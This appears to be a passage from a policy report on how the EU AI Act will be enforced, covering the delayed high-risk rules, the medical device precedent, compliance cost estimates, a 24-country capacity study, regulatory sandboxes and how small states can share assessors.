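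Team-NB, an association of assessors, objected that the extra year until August 2028 doesn't make up for the almost two years that legislators had let pass. Before then, authorities have to designate the notified bodies, and those bodies have to assess the products. Team-NB has an interest in easier procedures, but no one disputes that designation has to come before assessment.

### What happened with medical devices

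The EU has already had a shortage of assessors under a new law, its 2017 regulation on medical devices. The regulation, which the PIP scandal helped to shape, made every existing notified body reapply under stricter rules. The figures below, from the Commission and the industry, cover the first years of the new system.

| Date | Notified bodies and their work |
|---|---|
| November 2017 | Notified bodies can apply for designation |
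| January 2019 | First designation, 14 months later |
| May 2021 | The regulation starts to apply, with about 20 notified bodies |
| October 2022 | Manufacturers have filed 8,120 applications and received 1,990 certificates |
| January 2023 | 36 notified bodies, with 26 more applying |

Manufacturers typically waited 13 to 18 months for a certificate. More than 20,000 certificates issued under the old law were due to expire by May 2024, and the notified bodies had issued fewer than a tenth as many new ones. Hospitals risked losing devices that nobody had found unsafe, so in March 2023 the EU extended the deadlines for older devices to the end of 2027 or 2028, depending on the device's risk.

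If AI designations also take 14 months and begin in early 2027, the first will come in spring 2028, a few months before the rules for medical products apply. A manufacturer that then waited at least 13 months for its certificate would receive it in mid-2029.

The outcome may be better than that. Notified bodies that meet certain conditions can already assess AI under the medical device law. Old AI systems are exempt until their design changes significantly, whereas most medical devices on the market needed a new certificate. Manufacturers also caused part of the medical backlog, because many applied late or sent incomplete files.

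The organisations that assess medical devices will also have to take on the AI assessments while they are still working through the medical ones. The extended deadlines for older devices fall in December 2027 and December 2028, one before and one after the date for medical AI. Engineers who understand both medicine and neural networks can work on only one audit at a time. The medical precedent also suggests that governments tend to respond to a shortage of assessors by postponing assessments, since extending certificates was the fastest change the EU could make.

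### Why the Commission wanted to delay

The Commission gave a lack of capacity as one of its main reasons for postponing the high-risk rules. In its proposal, it cited the late designation of national authorities and assessment bodies, and the absence of harmonised standards, guidance and compliance tools. It feared that these gaps would make compliance much more expensive and slow down innovation.

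The evidence for this came from consultations. The Commission received 718 responses to three of them in spring 2025, 513 to another that autumn and 106 from a panel of small companies. The consultations covered several digital laws, and companies with complaints were more likely to take part. The Commission carried out no formal impact assessment, saying that the changes were technical and left no policy options worth comparing. That is hard to accept for a delay of sixteen months, because leaving people without the law's protection for that long also has drawbacks. But anyone could verify that the standards and authorities were missing.

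A delay also rewards the governments that caused it. A state that had ignored the 2025 deadline got more time, while one that had hired inspectors on time had staff with little to enforce. The fixed dates in the final law are better in this respect than the Commission's original plan, under which slow work on standards would have pushed the deadline back further.

### Estimates of compliance costs

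The most often quoted figures for the cost of the AI Act come from the impact assessment the Commission published with its original 2021 proposal. It assumed that an average high-risk system costs €170,000 to develop.

| Item | Estimated cost |
|---|---|
| Meeting the requirements for one system | €6,000–7,000 |
| Verifying that the system meets them | €3,000–7,500 |
| Human oversight, for the organisation using the system | €5,000–8,000 a year |

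A supporting study by the think tank CEPS and two consultancies estimated the cost at about €29,000 per system, including human oversight, for a company that had done none of the required work before. It also estimated that a company without a quality management system would pay €193,000–330,000 to set one up and about €71,000 a year to maintain it.

The quality management system is the main compliance expense for a small company. A start-up with one CV-screening tool could spend more on the system than on developing the tool, while a large software company already has such a system and can spread the cost over fifty products. The final law reduces this burden by letting small companies adapt their procedures to their size.

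All these numbers are forecasts made before the law was final and before the technical standards that determine much of the work existed. They are too uncertain to show whether the Act is worth its cost. The Commission's later estimate that the 2026 changes could save €297–433 million is also a forecast, made for its own proposal before lawmakers amended it. Real figures will be available only after providers have completed some assessments.

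The estimates also cover only what companies pay, not what a government planning its own regime would spend to run it. An authority that carries out no inspections costs little to run and makes compliance look cheap for companies.

### A study of 24 countries

Qiao and colleagues provide the broadest recent comparison of national capacity, published by the World Internet Conference in November 2026. It covers 13 high-income countries, eight upper-middle-income countries (including China, Brazil and Vietnam) and three poorer ones (Egypt, Ethiopia and India). The study concerns the most advanced AI models, so it is only indirect evidence about hiring tools or medical devices.

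The researchers drew up 130 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a country has an official channel for AI incidents. They looked for answers in laws, official websites, membership lists and similar public sources up to 31 August 2026. They then grouped the questions under 22 indicators and graded each country on each indicator, using five grades from S (highest) to D. They describe a country graded S or A as having "relatively stable arrangements".

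Six questions concern independent verification:

- whether a law requires outside or official assessment of certain AI systems before use;
- whether the government runs or recognises an assessment or certification scheme, even a voluntary one;
- whether the national accreditation body covers AI management-system certificates;
- whether any domestic organisation has obtained an AI certificate;
- whether systems in use face continuing supervision or periodic reassessment;
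- whether officials have published conclusions about specific systems or organisations since 2024.

To get an A, a country needs a yes to one of the first two questions and one of the last two. The table compares the results on this indicator with those on three others.

| Indicator | Countries with an S or A | What an A requires |
|---|---|---|
| Independent verification | More than 40% | An assessment scheme, plus supervision rules or published conclusions |
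| Incident response | About 40% | An emergency plan, a real response or exercise, and coordination, review or recovery |
| Incident reporting | About a quarter | A channel, a legal duty to report and public records of real incidents |
| Mutual recognition and cross-border enforcement | Fewer than 30% | Joint investigations, decisions on foreign providers, and a route for disputes or market access |

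Countries score higher on verification than on incident reporting partly because the verification standard is easier to meet. A country can earn an A on verification by legally requiring assessment and supervision, even if no assessor has ever examined a system. For an A on incident reporting, its officials must have published records of handling at least one real case. The higher scores therefore don't show that countries are better at verifying systems than at learning from accidents.

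The name of the last indicator is misleading too. A country can get an A without belonging to any international arrangement for recognising accreditation, and membership counts only towards the top grade. The figure of fewer than 30% mostly measures joint enforcement, so it is weak evidence of whether governments accept foreign certificates.

The reliance on public documents skews the results in both directions. When the researchers found no evidence of an arrangement, they recorded a "no", although they warn that it might still exist. In China, for instance, public documents show the filing rules but not the quality of the regulator's tests. A government that publishes ambitious rules but never applies them may look better than it should. The researchers reduced this problem by requiring records of real action for some questions.

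None of the 130 questions covers how many inspectors or assessors a country has, or how long companies wait. The study names its sources and grading rules, but its contributors include people from AI companies such as Alibaba Cloud, Baidu and Huawei, which have an interest in how such assessments turn out. It is most useful as a checklist of institutions for governments, and the low figure for incident reporting is a plausible warning even though the test was strict. A reporting duty achieves little without a working channel, as New York found when most test calls never reached the right agency.

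### Sandboxes as training for regulators

Britain's financial regulator started the first regulatory sandbox, a supervised trial of new products, in 2016. It was for financial technology, and about 70% of EU states now have a sandbox for that field, according to *Operationalising AI Regulatory Sandboxes under the EU AI Act* (Ahern, 2025). The AI Act requires every member state to have a sandbox for AI, alone or together with other states. The 2026 amendment moved the deadline from August 2026 to 2027.

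A sandbox can be a good way for an inexperienced regulator to learn. Suppose a start-up brings in its CV-screening tool. Officials see how the company chose its training data, discuss which groups it should compare and watch it test the tool. They can make mistakes before anyone's certificate or fine depends on their judgment, and use what they learned when they inspect other tools. The start-up gets free advice, and authorities won't fine it for breaches during the trial if it follows their guidance in good faith.

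Ahern examined the Act and the preparations member states had made public by June 2025, and expects three problems, the first of which is capacity. Sandboxes take a lot of staff time for each participant, and a regulator still looking for AI specialists would have to assign some of them to a handful of companies. General advice centres can help many more small firms with the same effort. Yet the Act obliges authorities to keep up with demand and give start-ups priority.

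Coordination is another problem, because the 27 sandboxes can interpret the same wording differently. If one country's officials accept a weak form of human oversight and another's do not, companies will apply to the lenient sandbox and then rely on its advice elsewhere in the EU. Ahern calls this "sandbox arbitrage" and wants the Commission and the board of national AI authorities to set common rules.

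Companies may also choose not to join a sandbox, because participation is voluntary and requires them to show an unfinished product to a future inspector. The sandbox can't relax the AI Act's requirements, and completing it creates no presumption that a system complies. The company receives a report that notified bodies and authorities must take into account favourably, but the system still has to go through the normal assessment. Following a harmonised standard, once one exists, gives a company more legal certainty and requires it to reveal less to regulators.

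There is little evidence on whether sandboxes work. Ahern cites studies that link financial sandboxes to more venture investment, and mixed findings on whether they increased competition. Neither result shows that regulators became better at their job or that products were safer. Authorities could test this at little expense by publishing what they learned from each case, leaving out trade secrets, and by recording whether products that had been through a sandbox later needed fewer corrections than other products.

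A sandbox also can't replace inspections. Like voluntary certification, it attracts companies that are willing to show their work, and officials who spend months helping a company may find it hard to punish it later. Having different people help companies and enforce the rules would be sensible, though a small authority may not have enough staff.

### How a smaller state can economise

A country with a few million people can't build a large AI inspectorate, a national testing laboratory and several assessment bodies. It can save money in three ways, but each creates a new weakness.

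| Approach | What it saves | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Existing sector regulators supervise AI in their own fields | A new agency, and the time to learn each field | Each has too few AI cases to develop expertise |
| Assessors from other countries do the work | A domestic testing industry | Queues, and dependence on another state's supervision |
| The state accepts foreign certificates | Repeated assessments | The certificate may not cover local people or uses |

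Cabas Arráiz found that two-thirds of the 30 countries he studied divide the work among existing regulators. A medicines agency knows how hospitals use diagnostic software, and a bank supervisor understands credit risk. Finland gave AI duties to its energy, transport and medicines authorities, among others. Cyprus instead made one office, the Commissioner of Communications, responsible for everything.

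If 15 regulators each hire one AI specialist, a single resignation can leave a regulator unable to inspect. The regulators may also reach different conclusions about the same software. AI hiring tools are particularly hard to oversee because many countries have no recruitment regulator with technical staff. A small team of engineers shared by all the regulators would solve much of this. Ireland planned a national AI Office to coordinate its 15 authorities.

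Combining roles in one office has its own risk. Malta's Digital Innovation Authority is a market surveillance authority and a notifying authority, and also awards voluntary recognitions to AI projects. If a recognised project turned out to break the law, the authority would have to act against a system it had publicly endorsed.

An EU state doesn't need its own notified body, because one designated anywhere in the Union can issue certificates valid in all 27 states. For example, a Cypriot maker of medical software can apply to a German notified body. Countries outside the EU could do something similar by approving assessors jointly with their neighbours.

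A small state that relies on foreign assessors is at a disadvantage when assessors are scarce. They may prefer large clients with repeat business, because a small foreign company with one product brings in less income for almost as much work. The state also has to trust the authority that supervises the assessor. In the PIP breast implant case, French and German courts disagreed about what the certifier had owed to patients. A state in this position should at least have the right to see assessors' full reports, repeat some of their tests and report poor work to the authority that approved them.

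Under Article 39 of the AI Act, assessment bodies outside the EU can do the work of notified bodies if their country has an agreement with the EU and they meet the same requirements. Vietnam's law also encourages mutual recognition. International arrangements between accreditation bodies help with this because their members accept one another's judgement that a certifier is competent.

Even a competent certifier may not have tested a system for conditions in the importing country. A hiring tool that treats groups fairly in Seoul may misread diplomas from Hanoi, and a tumour detector can perform worse on patients or scanners unlike those in its tests. Many certificates that are easily accepted abroad, such as those under ISO/IEC 42001, don't cover a product. Recognising foreign certificates can also weaken the importing country's own rules if the foreign scheme requires less.

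The importing state can limit this risk by accepting the foreign examination of the company's procedures, security and general performance, and asking only for an additional test on local cases, which the foreign assessor was least able to check. Ruling out a failure rate of 1% or more with 95% confidence takes 299 trials without a failure for each relevant group. A university hospital or a public employment service could help provide these trials. The local test would cost far less than a full assessment.

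Countries can share assessors more easily than inspectors. A foreign engineer can examine a model as well as a local engineer can, but only the national authority can force a hospital to stop using it, and patients and job applicants need somewhere to complain in their own language. A state with money for only five specialists should therefore employ them as inspectors to handle incident reports and repeat a sample of the foreign assessors' tests.
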